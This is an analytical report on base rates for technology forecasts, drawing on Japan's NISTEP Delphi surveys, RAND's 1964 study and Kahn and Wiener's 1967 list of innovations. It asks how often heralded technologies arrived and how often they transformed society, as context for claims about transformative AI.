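# How often technologies heralded as transformative went on to transform society

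## What counts as heralded, arrived and transformed

A heralded technology is one that a named source publicly predicted would arrive and matter greatly. Many such predictions were made in the later twentieth century. In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. Since 1971 Japanese government bodies have asked experts, about every five years, to predict when hundreds of technologies would become real. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, and several groups of researchers have checked whether the forecasts were right. Their findings bear on two questions that people tend to confuse, namely how often a heralded technology arrived at all and how often it then changed society.

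The question matters now because some people expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Rebecca Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, treats the grander claims, such as an end to the need for work, as part of the hype that often comes with a new technology. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, writes that for centuries attention has gone to whoever made the more dramatic forecast, which is a reason to expect exaggeration. (GPT here means general-purpose technology, one like electricity that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.) If most heralded technologies disappointed, a listener should perhaps apply some discount to a claim about AI, where the discount is how much less the listener believes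 the claim than the claimant does.

Not everyone accepts the comparison between AI and past technologies. In *Beyond the AI hype*, the think tank CFG grants that some sceptical worries about AI are well founded, but warns that others may underrate what is distinctive about it. Hanson himself expects transformative AI eventually. A poor record for past technologies would therefore not settle whether AI will transform society, but it would provide a starting estimate.

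### Base rates and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "outside view" for judging a case by how similar cases turned out before looking at its details. The similar cases are called the reference class. The outside view starts from the base rate, which is the share of the reference class that had a given outcome.

Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, explains the idea with a failure of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, everyone privately wrote down how long the rest would take, and the estimates clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that of those that had, he could think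 of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Fox already knew this when he wrote his own estimate a few minutes earlier, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

Out of ten such teams, about four never finish and the other six take seven to ten years. The base rate of finishing is therefore 60% with no time limit, but zero within two years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book. The project therefore counts as a success only if the measure is finished textbooks rather than changed classrooms.

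Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this one case a fluke, and rests his argument on general grounds: a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. He treats the base rate as an anchor and then adjusts it. Asked the height of a woman in New York, one guesses the city's average for women, and guesses higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. (Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, governs how far to move.)

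The choice of reference class matters because any case belongs to many classes. An electric air taxi is both a new kind of aircraft and a product with an announced launch date, and those two groups have different histories. Kahn and Wiener's list includes business computers and human hibernation for months or years. Anyone who uses the whole list as the reference class for AI is assuming, among other things, that AI has no more in common with the computers than with the hibernation.

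### A ladder of outcomes

"It came true" can mean several things, and it helps to set them out as rungs.

| Rung | What has to be true | Keyword in Japan's surveys | A technology that got this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Somebody has built one that works, if only a prototype | Development | The flying car |
| In practical use | It is economically viable and people can obtain it | Practical use | The videophone of 1970 |
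| In wide use | Its use is common and ordinary | Widespread use | Satellite television |
| Society changed | A large, lasting change in how a society produces, lives or governs itself is owed to it | None | The computer |

The lower three rungs follow the definitions in *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). The survey's fourth keyword, "elucidation", means working out a principle or a phenomenon, and belongs below the ladder because there is no technology yet at that stage. One example may be enough to count as practical use, since NISTEP illustrates the term with the completion of the first object that someone could present for use.

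From here on, arrival means that the technology works and is available in the form forecast, whether or not many people use it. This is the practical-use rung, and transformation is the top rung. The lag is the time between arrival and either wide use or a measurable effect on society. Writers disagree about how big a change must be to count as transformation. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that some require a change as large as the one brought by electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others require something far more drastic.

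The flying car is still hard to place. In the United States it is on the lowest rung. Uber's air-taxi division, Uber Elevate, expected services to launch in 2023. Joby Aviation, which bought the division, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers then moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. According to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), at the start of December 2026 no eVTOL (an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically) had a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of an aircraft design, and nobody had bought an air-taxi ticket. Electric aircraft did carry cargo that year under a federal trial programme, but the two that relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore need a runway, as conventional planes do.

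China is further along. Operators there sell tickets for sightseeing flights in pilotless two-seaters in two cities, but don't yet offer city commutes, as Moran (2026) reports in *The flying taxi has been “five years away”*. These air taxis don't drive on roads. Buyers who want a vehicle that does both are waiting on firms such as the Dutch company PAL-V, which has European approval to begin production and, according to van der Ceelen (2026) in *PAL-V*, promises its first deliveries within a year and a half. XPeng's version is a six-wheeled vehicle with a two-seat aircraft inside. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports more than 7,000 orders in *小鹏“陆地航母”订单破7000台* (2026), with deliveries planned from mid-2027 if XPeng gets the necessary certificates. An assessor grading "flying cars" today could defend either "demonstrated" or "in practical use", depending on whether the forecasters had in mind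 sightseeing flights in aircraft that don't drive.

How to classify the videophone depends on whether the word means a device or the practice of video calling. AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970, but found few subscribers. The special telephone with a screen reached practical use but went no further, although people now make video calls every day on laptops and mobile phones.

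Satellite television and the computer were both heralded and both arrived, but only the computer transformed society. Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts included direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers and the pervasive business use of computers. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of experts later put both among the four best. Satellite broadcasting mostly gave households more of what they already had, while computers changed how nearly every office works. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, whose blog post collects reasons to doubt that transformative AI will come in the next few decades, still list computers with steam engines and electricity among the technologies that radically changed the world. A panel that judges only whether a technology arrived will rate satellite television and computers equally, despite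 this difference in their effects.

The success rate for these four technologies is 100% on the lowest rung and 25% on the highest. Four hand-picked cases are no basis for estimating the rates for technology in general. But for any set of technologies, the rate can only stay level or fall as the required rung goes up, because reaching each rung requires reaching the one below it.

### One technology, scored two ways

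The Japanese surveys contain real examples, because their organisers asked about the same technology at different stages in different years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) follows several of them. In 1971 the experts expected someone to develop solar-cell materials with a conversion efficiency above 20% by 1984, and assessors later marked this as realised. In 1987 the topic was the practical use of large-area amorphous silicon cells with an efficiency above 20%, which the experts forecast for 1998 and assessors marked as unrealised. The comparison is imperfect because the later topic also specified the size and the material.

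Cloning shows more clearly how a forecast's wording affects whether a technology counts as having arrived. The 1971 topic was the development of a technique for cloning laboratory animals from body cells, which the experts expected by 2000. The 1982 topic was the widespread use of cloning and similar techniques to produce such animals, which they expected by 1999. Dolly, the sheep cloned from a body cell and announced in February 1997, comes close to satisfying the 1971 wording three years early, but a single sheep is not the widespread use specified in 1982.

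Some forecasts don't specify how widely a technology must be used, so the scorer has to guess. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Wide access might mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and the internet reached those numbers in different decades, so whether the forecast was right depends on which meaning the scorer chooses. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against a measurement.

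### The three choices behind any rate

Anyone who quotes a success rate for heralded technologies has chosen, whether or not they say so, whose announcements to count, which stage to call success, and by what date a technology must reach it.

It matters whose announcements are counted, because some sources commit themselves more firmly than others. Kahn and Wiener chose their own hundred items and called them very likely. In Japan, subcommittees of specialists draw up the topics, and a larger group of experts estimates when each will be realized. This group uses the Delphi method, answering the same questionnaire at least twice and seeing the group's earlier answers in between. Yokoo notes that the topics sometimes include incompatible technologies as alternatives, and sometimes a challenging one meant to probe where a field might go. A company with an aircraft to sell is promising that the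 aircraft will come, while no expert on such a panel is promising that everything on the list will.

Some forecasts don't herald a technology as transformative. NISTEP asked its respondents to grade each topic's importance to Japan, from "high" down to "unnecessary", and nobody claimed that topics near the bottom of that scale would matter much. Including these topics makes the reference class larger but less representative of world-changing claims. The scorer can exclude them, but must then also choose a cut-off.

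The date matters as much as it did for Kahneman's textbook. An undated forecast can never quite fail, because its defenders can always say that it has not happened yet. If the forecast has a date, the scorer has to decide how to treat a late arrival. If air taxis opened for business in New York in 2028, they would miss Uber Elevate's target of 2023, but a scorer who asked only whether they would ever arrive would count them as a hit. Some scorers compromise by accepting any arrival within a window around the date.

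### What the scored records measure

Most existing assessments only score whether a technology arrived, not whether it transformed society. In Japan, groups of experts mark each topic from a past survey as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. A topic counts as partially realised if only some of its contents came true, or if it came true from some points of view but not others. The experts do not compare the forecast year with the actual one because, as Yokoo explains, the actual year is often hard to determine. Each topic's wording specifies a stage of development, so a single percentage for a whole survey combines prototypes, products and things in everyday use.

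NISTEP's studies mostly leave out changes in society itself. Its 1997 report excluded, in principle, any topic that had no technological element and concerned only social and economic conditions. Its 2005 survey asked separately when a technology would be realised and when society would apply it, but neither question covers the effects of that use.

The grades for Kahn and Wiener's list come from Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight experts scored each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", with a middle grade for things that might still happen. A forecast passed if its average score fell within the top two grades, both of which require that the innovation has materialised. The top grade is also meant for a "truly remarkable" prediction, so the scores combine a forecast's boldness with its accuracy. The scale does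 not measure how the innovation affected society.

Tallies of dated forecasts are stricter about time, since the scorer checks each statement against an event or a published figure, but they are looser about subject. A study that Open Philanthropy commissioned includes a forecast of how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000, which has little to do with technology. Magazines' annual lists of breakthroughs include only heralded technologies, but the editors often don't give a date or say which rung a technology will reach, so anyone assessing the lists later has to supply both. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a journal paper, uses one such magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, as its case study.

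Within one set of technologies, the share that transformed society can be no larger than the share that came into use. This limit is not quite strict, because a technology may change society in a form that assessors weren't looking for, and they may then count it as never having arrived. Forecasters of the videophone, for example, correctly expected people to make video calls but were wrong about the device they would use.

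## Japan's national surveys and how many of their forecasts came true

About 70% of the forecasts in Japan's early national surveys eventually came true at least in part, but only roughly 18% had come fully true about twenty years after each survey. Which figure is the better base rate depends on how the experts produced their forecasts and on what later experts meant by "partially realised".

### How the experts arrive at a date

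The surveys use the Delphi method, developed by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and named after the site of an ancient Greek oracle. The experts never have to meet, which Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, considers an advantage in Japan because participants can settle differences of judgment on paper without confronting each other.

The eighth survey, which ran from September 2004 to January 2005, shows how the surveys worked. According to NISTEP's report on it, *科学技術の中長期発展に係る俯瞰的予測調査* (2005), more than 170 specialists in thirteen panels first wrote 858 topics, which in principle had to be achievable by 2035. Panel members then recommended people with deep knowledge of each field. NISTEP sent out 4,219 questionnaires and got 2,659 back. For each topic, respondents chose the period when it would happen, such as 2011 to 2015, or answered that it would never happen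 or that they didn't know. NISTEP told them to assume that no world war or economy-wrecking natural disaster would happen in the next thirty years.

A few months later, NISTEP sent the same people the same questions with a summary of everyone's answers, and received 2,239 replies. It used the median date from this second round as the forecast and also published the range containing the middle half of the answers.

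The second round mainly makes the experts agree more. In 2004–05, the middle range of their forecasts shrank, on average, to about two-thirds of its first-round width. A few forecasts also moved a long way, such as the expected date for a general-purpose quantum computer, which went from 2024 to 2030. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found smaller shifts in the tenth survey. The median moved in about a fifth of the topics, usually to a date two or three years later, and the range narrowed in about half.

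Between rounds, though, the questionnaire gives respondents new information only about their colleagues' opinions, not about the technology. *技術予測調査報告書の概要* (科学技術庁, 1977), the Japanese Science and Technology Agency's summary of the second survey, supposes that people with little confidence in their own answers go along with the majority. A narrow range of dates is therefore a sign of agreement, but only weak evidence that the forecast is right.

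The median also hides the forecasts of experts who see further than the rest. In the sixth survey, published in 1997, experts who had answered just before Dolly the sheep was announced expected the practical use of cloning livestock from body cells in 2015. The Japanese original of Yokoo's article on the surveys, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), uses this case to explain how to read the dates. It suggests that the 1971 survey's forecast of 2000 for cloning laboratory animals meant little more than that about half of the experts thought it possible in the long run.

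On that reading, a technology that fails to arrive by its median date may surprise only half of the panel.

### What the assessors found

The Science and Technology Agency ran the first four surveys, and NISTEP has run them since the fifth. The number of topics grew from 644 in 1971 to 656 in 1977, 800 in 1982, 1,071 in 1987 and 1,149 in 1992, while the number of respondents varied between about 1,300 and 2,500. Each survey covers about the next thirty years. The twelfth has about 836 topics and extends to 2055. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024) invited experts to take part in it.

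This continuity is unusual. Cuhls reports that most other countries stopped forecasting in the 1970s because their forecasts had missed the oil shock. Japan's planners concluded instead that an unpredictable future made it more important to keep their information up to date. Because the surveys continued, Japanese experts have been able to grade their predecessors' forecasts, starting at the time of the fifth survey.

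The best-known grading took place in 2009, alongside the ninth survey. That survey's twelve panels divided up the topics from the first five surveys and graded each topic by consensus. Yokoo reports that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. The share that had come true exactly as described rises over time, but the 30% that had not come true even in part does not shrink. She concludes that these topics either cannot be achieved within a few decades or no longer serve a purpose.

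The 70% figure includes forecasts that came true late, because the panels did not compare forecast years with actual ones, which are often hard to determine. A technology forecast for 1985 and completed in 2008 counts the same as one completed in 1985. The figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a technology forecast to arrive within ten years will do so.

### How far the figure rests on partial credit

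The results look less impressive when broken down by grade. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), reports how each survey's topics stood about twenty years later.

| Survey | Topics in survey | Graded in | Fully realised | Partially realised | Unrealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
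| Third (1982) | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| Average, weighted by topics | 4,320 | | 18% | 53% | 29% |

The last row is this report's calculation, not the institute's, and is approximate because assessors did not grade every topic. On these numbers, three out of every four "realised" topics were only partially realised. Counting each partial realisation as half a success would give a success rate of about 44%, and counting only full realisations would give 18%.

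In the 2004 grading, NISTEP's assessors could grade a forecast as partially realised either when part of it had come true or when its wording was too vague to tell whether it had. A forecast with this grade had therefore not necessarily come true even in part.

The grade "partially realised" can be generous. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that the 2009 panels picked out as having arrived more than five years ahead of their forecast dates, and all thirteen have this grade. They include tourist trips around the earth by spaceship and gene therapy for many genetic diseases, both forecast for 2016. Another is a balance in the earth's heat budget, to be achieved by using natural energy and limiting the heat that people release. The planet was still warming in 2009, so the panel can't have given the grade for achieving that balance.

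Artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought processes is also on the list. The experts of 1992 expected it to be developed by 2017, and the 2009 panel marked it as partially realised, thirteen years before the release of ChatGPT. *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's users felt they were talking to a person. The topic doesn't specify how closely the machine must mimic thought or at what tasks, so a panel could have given the same grade much earlier or years later.

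The fourth survey showed the same pattern as the 1992 survey. In 2004, assessors counted 64 of its topics as realised even though their forecast dates had not yet come, but only three of those were fully realised.

### Why fewer forecasts came fully true

The share of topics fully realised after about twenty years fell with every survey, from 28% for the first to 10% for the fifth. The unrealised share did not rise, at 36% for the first survey and 32% for the fifth, but more topics were partially realised. This suggests that the topics or the grading had changed, rather than that Japan's experts were getting worse at forecasting or that technology was slowing down.

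The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) points to a change in the mix of topics. From the third survey on, the panels wrote proportionately more topics about understanding a phenomenon or about wide use, and fewer about developing a technology or putting it into practice. Topics about understanding rose from 1% of the first survey to 6% of the fifth, and topics about wide use rose from 19% to 27%. Assessors often choose the middle grade for topics about wide use, because wide use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge.

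This explanation is plausible, but it can account for less than half of the fall. Suppose no topic about understanding or wide use ever came fully true, so that all the first survey's full realisations came from the other 80% of its topics. Those other topics would then have had a full realisation rate of 35%. They made up about 67% of the fifth survey, so at the same rate about 23% of that survey's topics would have been fully realised. The actual figure was 10%.

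One possible explanation is how far ahead the forecasts looked. The institute sorted the topics by how soon the experts expected them, and near-term topics fell from 24% of the first survey to less than 2% of the fifth. When assessors check a survey after twenty years, a technology expected within a few years has had most of that time to go from partly to fully realised, while one expected after eighteen years has had almost none. A survey with few near-term topics should therefore show fewer full realisations, even if its experts are just as good.

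The institute also defends the later forecasts on the grounds that the few topics from the fifth survey that fully came true all had high importance scores, whereas many important topics from the first survey remained unrealised. If so, the 10% of topics that came true from the fifth survey included more that mattered than the 28% from the first. That doesn't show that any of these technologies transformed society, because the scores record how important the experts expected a topic to be for Japan.

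### Which topics count

The rate also depends on how the assessors treat forecasts that are not yet due. In 2004, NISTEP's assessors left out any topic with a forecast date of 2005 or later, unless it had already come true, in which case they counted it as a success. This rule can only raise the rate, because the forecasts counted before their due date are all successes.

In the fourth survey, 202 of the 1,071 topics had dates of 2005 or later. The assessors counted the 64 of these that had already come true at least in part and dropped the other 138, which gave 617 successes out of 933, or 66%. Leaving out all 202 would have given 553 successes out of 869, or 64%. Counting every topic would have given 58%, but would have treated some forecasts as failures years before they were due.

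In 2004, assessors graded the 2,938 topics in the four surveys. They marked 712 (24%) as fully realised, 1,308 (45%) as partially realised and 918 (31%) as unrealised. These results are better than the twenty-year averages, partly because forecasts in the first three surveys had had an extra five to fifteen years to come true, and partly because the fifth survey, which had the lowest share of fully realised topics, was not yet included.

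A comparison of the 2004 grades with the earlier ones shows how far the topics moved in the meantime.

| Survey | Fully realised at about twenty years | Fully realised in 2004 | At least partially realised at about twenty years | At least partially realised in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 34% | 64% | 69% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 27% | 84% | 68% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 24% | 71% | 73% |

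As Yokoo describes, the share of forecasts fully realised rises by a few points in each survey. The unrealised share of the first survey fell from 36% to 31% in fifteen years, so her claim that 30% remain unrealised is roughly right, though that share may not be completely fixed.

In 1994, assessors judged that 84% of the second survey's topics had been at least partially realised, but in 2004 the figure was only 68%. Too few technologies fall out of use in a decade to explain a drop of 16 percentage points, so the 2004 assessors must have been stricter about partial realisation or counted a different set of topics. If the 1994 assessors also counted topics realised early but left out other topics that weren't yet due, that rule would have raised the figure more in 1994 than in 2004, because more of the forecasts were still open.

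There is a smaller disagreement over the fourth survey. For 2004, both NISTEP and 未来工学研究所 put the fully realised share at 16%, but NISTEP gives 50% partially realised and 34% unrealised, while 未来工学研究所 gives 55% and 29%. Differences of this size suggest that the total is better quoted as "about two-thirds to three-quarters" than as a precise figure.

### Near and distant forecasts

NISTEP sorted the topics by how far ahead the forecast date lay, though nobody compared the dates one by one. In three of the first four surveys, about 90% of the technologies expected within ten years had been at least partly realized by 2004. The rate fell steadily for forecasts further ahead.

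| Forecast date, in years after the survey | At least partially realised by 2004 |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | about 90% |
| 11–15 | about 80% |
| 16–20 | about 70% |
| 21–25 | about 50% |
| 25–30 | about 30% |

NISTEP takes this as evidence that the experts forecast the near future accurately. To some extent they probably did, since a technology expected within ten years usually exists in some form already. But the nearer forecasts also had more time to come true late. By 2004, a technology that the experts of 1971 had expected by 1981 had had at least 23 extra years to arrive, while one expected in 2000 had had only four. Without arrival dates, there is no way to tell how much of the 90% came true on time.

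For judging new forecasts against this record, the success rates by time horizon are still more useful than the overall average, which depends on how many easy, near-term topics a panel happened to write. A claim about a technology thirty years away is best compared with the last row of the table, where most forecasts had not come true even with partial credit.

### Forecasts that kept coming back

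The clearest successes are services that people now use over the internet. In 1971 the experts expected direct access to overseas databanks by 1987 and a worldwide real-time network for booking transport and hotels by 1980, although they thought the network would cover only large hotels in big cities and resorts. Later surveys added a nationwide system for exchanging second-hand goods (forecast for 1994) and an electronic library of books, pictures and films (forecast for 2005). As Yokoo points out, none of the topics used the word "internet".

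The forecasts were less accurate when they specified the equipment. The 1992 survey included a forecast that an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, would reach almost every country by 2004. Assessors marked it as unrealised because another technology provided the international connections instead.

The prevention of cancer metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, is the best example of a forecast whose date kept moving back. Experts surveyed in 1977 expected a practical technique by 1993. In 1982 the expected date was 1999 or 2003, depending on the panel; in 1987 it was 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 it was 2007 or 2011. The ninth survey, published in 2010, put the development of a suitable drug in 2023 and its general clinical use in 2032. The expected date of development thus moved back 30 years in the 33 years between the 1977 and 2010 surveys.

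Someone who knew only that the 1977 survey put the technique sixteen years away would have had no special reason to doubt the forecast. By 1992, the earlier surveys gave good reason for doubt, because they showed that experts had been predicting about the same wait for fifteen years. A base rate for the whole survey leaves out this kind of history, which is specific to each technology.

The surveys also repeat topics, which affects the statistics. Cancer metastasis appears seven times in the first five surveys, because the third, fourth and fifth each listed it in two fields, so a single unsolved problem could count as seven failures. Network services likewise count as several successes. The 4,320 topics therefore cover considerably fewer separate technologies and are not independent tests of the experts' judgment.

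Road traffic control appeared in the surveys just as often, and its grades are hard to reconcile. The first survey's topic was a system to keep traffic flowing smoothly in cities of more than a million people, which the experts expected by 1983. Assessors marked it as unrealised. The third survey's topic was the wide use of such a system in cities of more than half a million. That forecast was more demanding, because it included smaller cities and required wide use, yet it was marked as partially realised. Different panels may have assessed the two topics, or the slight changes in wording may have affected their grades.

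A forecast that has come true may not stay fulfilled, either. The first two surveys forecast a nationwide emergency medical network, and according to Yokoo, Japan has basically built one. The ninth survey still included an emergency care system that could correct regional differences, and its experts expected one in 2021. Yokoo suggests that the established system had become inadequate as society changed.

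### The 2022 reassessment

After the ninth survey, the official grading paused for more than a decade. NISTEP then commissioned the Institute for Future Engineering to grade the surveys of the 1990s and 2001 more systematically. 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022) reports that, once again, about 70% of topics had come true at least in part, based on 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys.

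The method was better than the earlier panels' discussions. The institute's researchers first looked for published evidence, such as press releases and news reports, that each technology existed as described. Where they found none, they asked NISTEP's network of experts through an online questionnaire. Finally, people with experience of earlier surveys reviewed the doubtful cases and checked the other grades, in interviews and in meetings for each field. Published evidence at least lets a reader check the basis for a grade, although a press release may well overstate what a company has achieved.

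The set of topics differs from those of earlier gradings. It contains all 1,065 topics from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had marked as unrealised and that had no counterpart in later surveys. The last group makes the 70% harder to reach, because all its forecasts had already failed once. Without them, the rate for the other 1,449 topics would be between 67%, if all the old failures had since come true, and 77%, if none had.

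The seventh survey also looked ahead to about 2030, so some of its forecasts were probably not yet due in 2022, which may make the new score somewhat harsher than the one from 2004. But the institute kept the generous definition of partial realisation, which still covers ill-defined topics that have come true "to some extent", and its summary combines full and partial realisations in a single figure. That total agrees with the 2009 result, which is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether full realisations have continued to fall.

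### Whether to count at all

Cuhls quotes the rates for the first four surveys but argues that counting realisations is the wrong way to evaluate them, because the surveys exist to shape the future rather than predict it. A government may respond to a forecast by changing its priorities and withdrawing support for the technology, which then fails to appear. Cuhls thinks the survey can have succeeded in such a case, even though assessors have to count the forecast as a failure.

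Forecasts can also influence which technologies companies develop. Cuhls reports that in 1972 government ministries used the results of the first survey to signal clearly to companies that they should back the fax machine. If the fax then arrived on schedule, the forecast was part of the reason.

She is right that a realisation rate is a poor measure of a survey's usefulness. Her objection matters less when the surveys are used as a reference class, because a base rate only records how often technologies of a certain kind arrived, whatever the cause. But it does help identify that kind as technologies that specialists considered feasible within thirty years, in a country whose ministries and companies were reading the list. Magazine predictions that nobody acted on could well have a lower realisation rate.

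A more awkward problem is that the people grading the old forecasts were mostly specialists in the field concerned, sitting on panels for the next survey. NISTEP had already noticed that experts tend to think highly of their own subjects, so in 2004 it asked about 2,000 respondents to rate fields other than their own. Specialists generally rated the benefits of their own fields higher than outsiders did. The test covered future benefits rather than past forecasts, but specialists may be similarly generous when judging whether forecasts in their field came true.

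### Other countries

A score from another country would help show whether the Japanese result is peculiar to Japan. Germany is a good candidate because its assessors could grade many of the same forecasts without belonging to the Japanese panels. Cuhls's institute, the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, worked with NISTEP on the fifth and sixth surveys. Germany ran its own version of the fifth a year after Japan, and about 30% of the topics in the sixth were the same in both countries.

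Published scores of this kind are rare. The Korean researchers 홍 and 김 write in *환경 변화를 반영한 미래 유망 기술 재평가 모델 개발* that Germany, Britain and Japan are among the countries that have tried to evaluate their foresight work, but that evaluation has been limited overall. Much of it also concerns how well an exercise was run rather than whether its technologies arrived.

South Korea also has national surveys, and the first four relied mainly on the Delphi method. *Development of post-evaluation model for future and emerging technology item* proposes a way to grade Korea's past choices of promising technologies. Specialists judge how far each technology has been realised, how much it has grown, and whether its potential has increased or shrunk since it was selected. It would be useful to add the judgement of potential to the Japanese grades, since a technology can be realised on time but matter less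 than people hoped.

The only figure from Korea is much lower than Japan's. *빅데이터와 AI기술로 미래 10대 유망기술 예측* (2020), a press release from the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI), put the worldwide accuracy of forecasts made by methods such as Delphi at 30% to 40%. It gave no source and didn't define accuracy, so the figure can't serve as an independent check on the Japanese record. The release was also introducing KISTI's rival method, which uses deep learning on some 16 million research papers to identify fast-growing technologies. The figure is close to the 34% of Japan's 1971 topics that assessors had marked as fully realised by 2004, so KISTI may have counted only full realisation.

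## The technology lists of the 1960s checked against the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener called their hundred innovations "very likely" by the end of the century, but only about 45 had come true when a panel of experts checked the list after 2000. By comparison, 70% of Japanese forecasts came true at least in part, and 18% had come fully true after about twenty years. An earlier American list, from RAND, has a worse record than Kahn and Wiener's. How much these scores count against the forecasters depends on how sure they were of each item and how strictly later graders judged it.

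### How RAND's panels arrived at their dates

Gordon and Helmer tried out the Delphi method in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), seven years before Japan's first survey. They approached about 150 people for six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Only 82 replied, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. A typical round brought in 14 or 15 questionnaires per panel, compared with an average of about 170 in the second round of Japan's eighth survey.

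The science panel first named inventions its members thought were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer narrowed the answers to 49 items and asked the panel how likely each was to arrive in successive periods up to 2013 and beyond. They used each expert's answers to work out the year by which an item had an even chance of arriving, then took the median of those years. In two further rounds, they told the panel what consensus had formed and asked dissenters for their reasons.

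A date on this list is therefore the year by which the typical panellist gave the item a 50% chance. Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the year by which they would be 90% confident, and that year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. At that ratio, an item given a 50% chance by 1984, twenty years after the report, would reach 90% in 2000.

Some of the dates were also unstable. When the science panel first forecast the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities, its median date was 2050. The median was 2000 in the next round and 1983 in the last. The rounds were about two months apart, so the forecast moved 67 years in roughly four months. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds and the panel's membership had changed, and they admit they can't tell what caused the shift. The final wording is also hard to grade, because an assessor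 has to decide whether antidepressants count.

Gordon and Helmer used the medians to describe the world at later dates. By 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, and people would have flown past Mars and Venus. By 2000 people would have landed on Mars, power stations would run on nuclear fusion, and large-scale ocean farming would provide new sources of food. The population panel instead predicted too little change, expecting about 5.1 billion people in 2000, roughly a billion too few.

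Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable. They thought perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for exact dates for things that happen gradually.

### A hundred innovations with one deadline

According to Muehlhauser, Kahn and Wiener assembled their 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, from five years of the Hudson Institute's work on the future. Kahn, who had made his name at RAND as a nuclear war strategist, had co-founded the institute as a rival research organisation in 1961. The book sets the end of the century as the deadline for all hundred innovations on its list, with no panel medians or separate dates.

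Many items combine several claims. One covers using nuclear explosives to excavate and mine, generate power, create extreme temperatures and pressures, and produce neutrons. Others, such as new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills, are so loosely worded that almost any outcome might satisfy them.

The book is also ambiguous about whether these are forecasts. Kahn and Wiener write in the introduction that they are not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser finds it more natural to read hundreds of their statements as predictions. This seems right for the hundred innovations, since the list's title calls them very likely.

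### What Albright's judges decided

The eight judges in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* had experience in a range of scientific fields, some in industry and some in universities. Each graded all hundred forecasts independently on this scale:

| Score | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A truly remarkable prediction that has materialised |
| 2 | Okay | A good prediction of an innovation that has materialised |
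| 3 | Not Yet | It might still occur but has not happened |
| 4 | Oops | Just wrong |
| 5 | What? | "What were they thinking?" |

About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning their average score was 2 or lower. In a summary for Bell Labs, Albright reported that more than 55–60% did not occur in the twentieth century, which would make the success rate slightly lower. The rate was about 80% for forecasts about computers and communications, far higher than for the rest.

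Averaging the judges' ratings can fail a forecast that most of them accept and pass one that half of them reject. If seven judges rate a forecast "Okay" and the eighth rates it "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think the innovation has arrived. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, because each "Bingo" offsets a "Not Yet".

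Muehlhauser accepts that averaging these grades is technically improper, but guesses that it makes little difference to the overall result. He may well be right, but nobody can check without the individual scores. The judges differed greatly in how many of the hundred items they thought had occurred, and they disagreed most about the vaguest ones.

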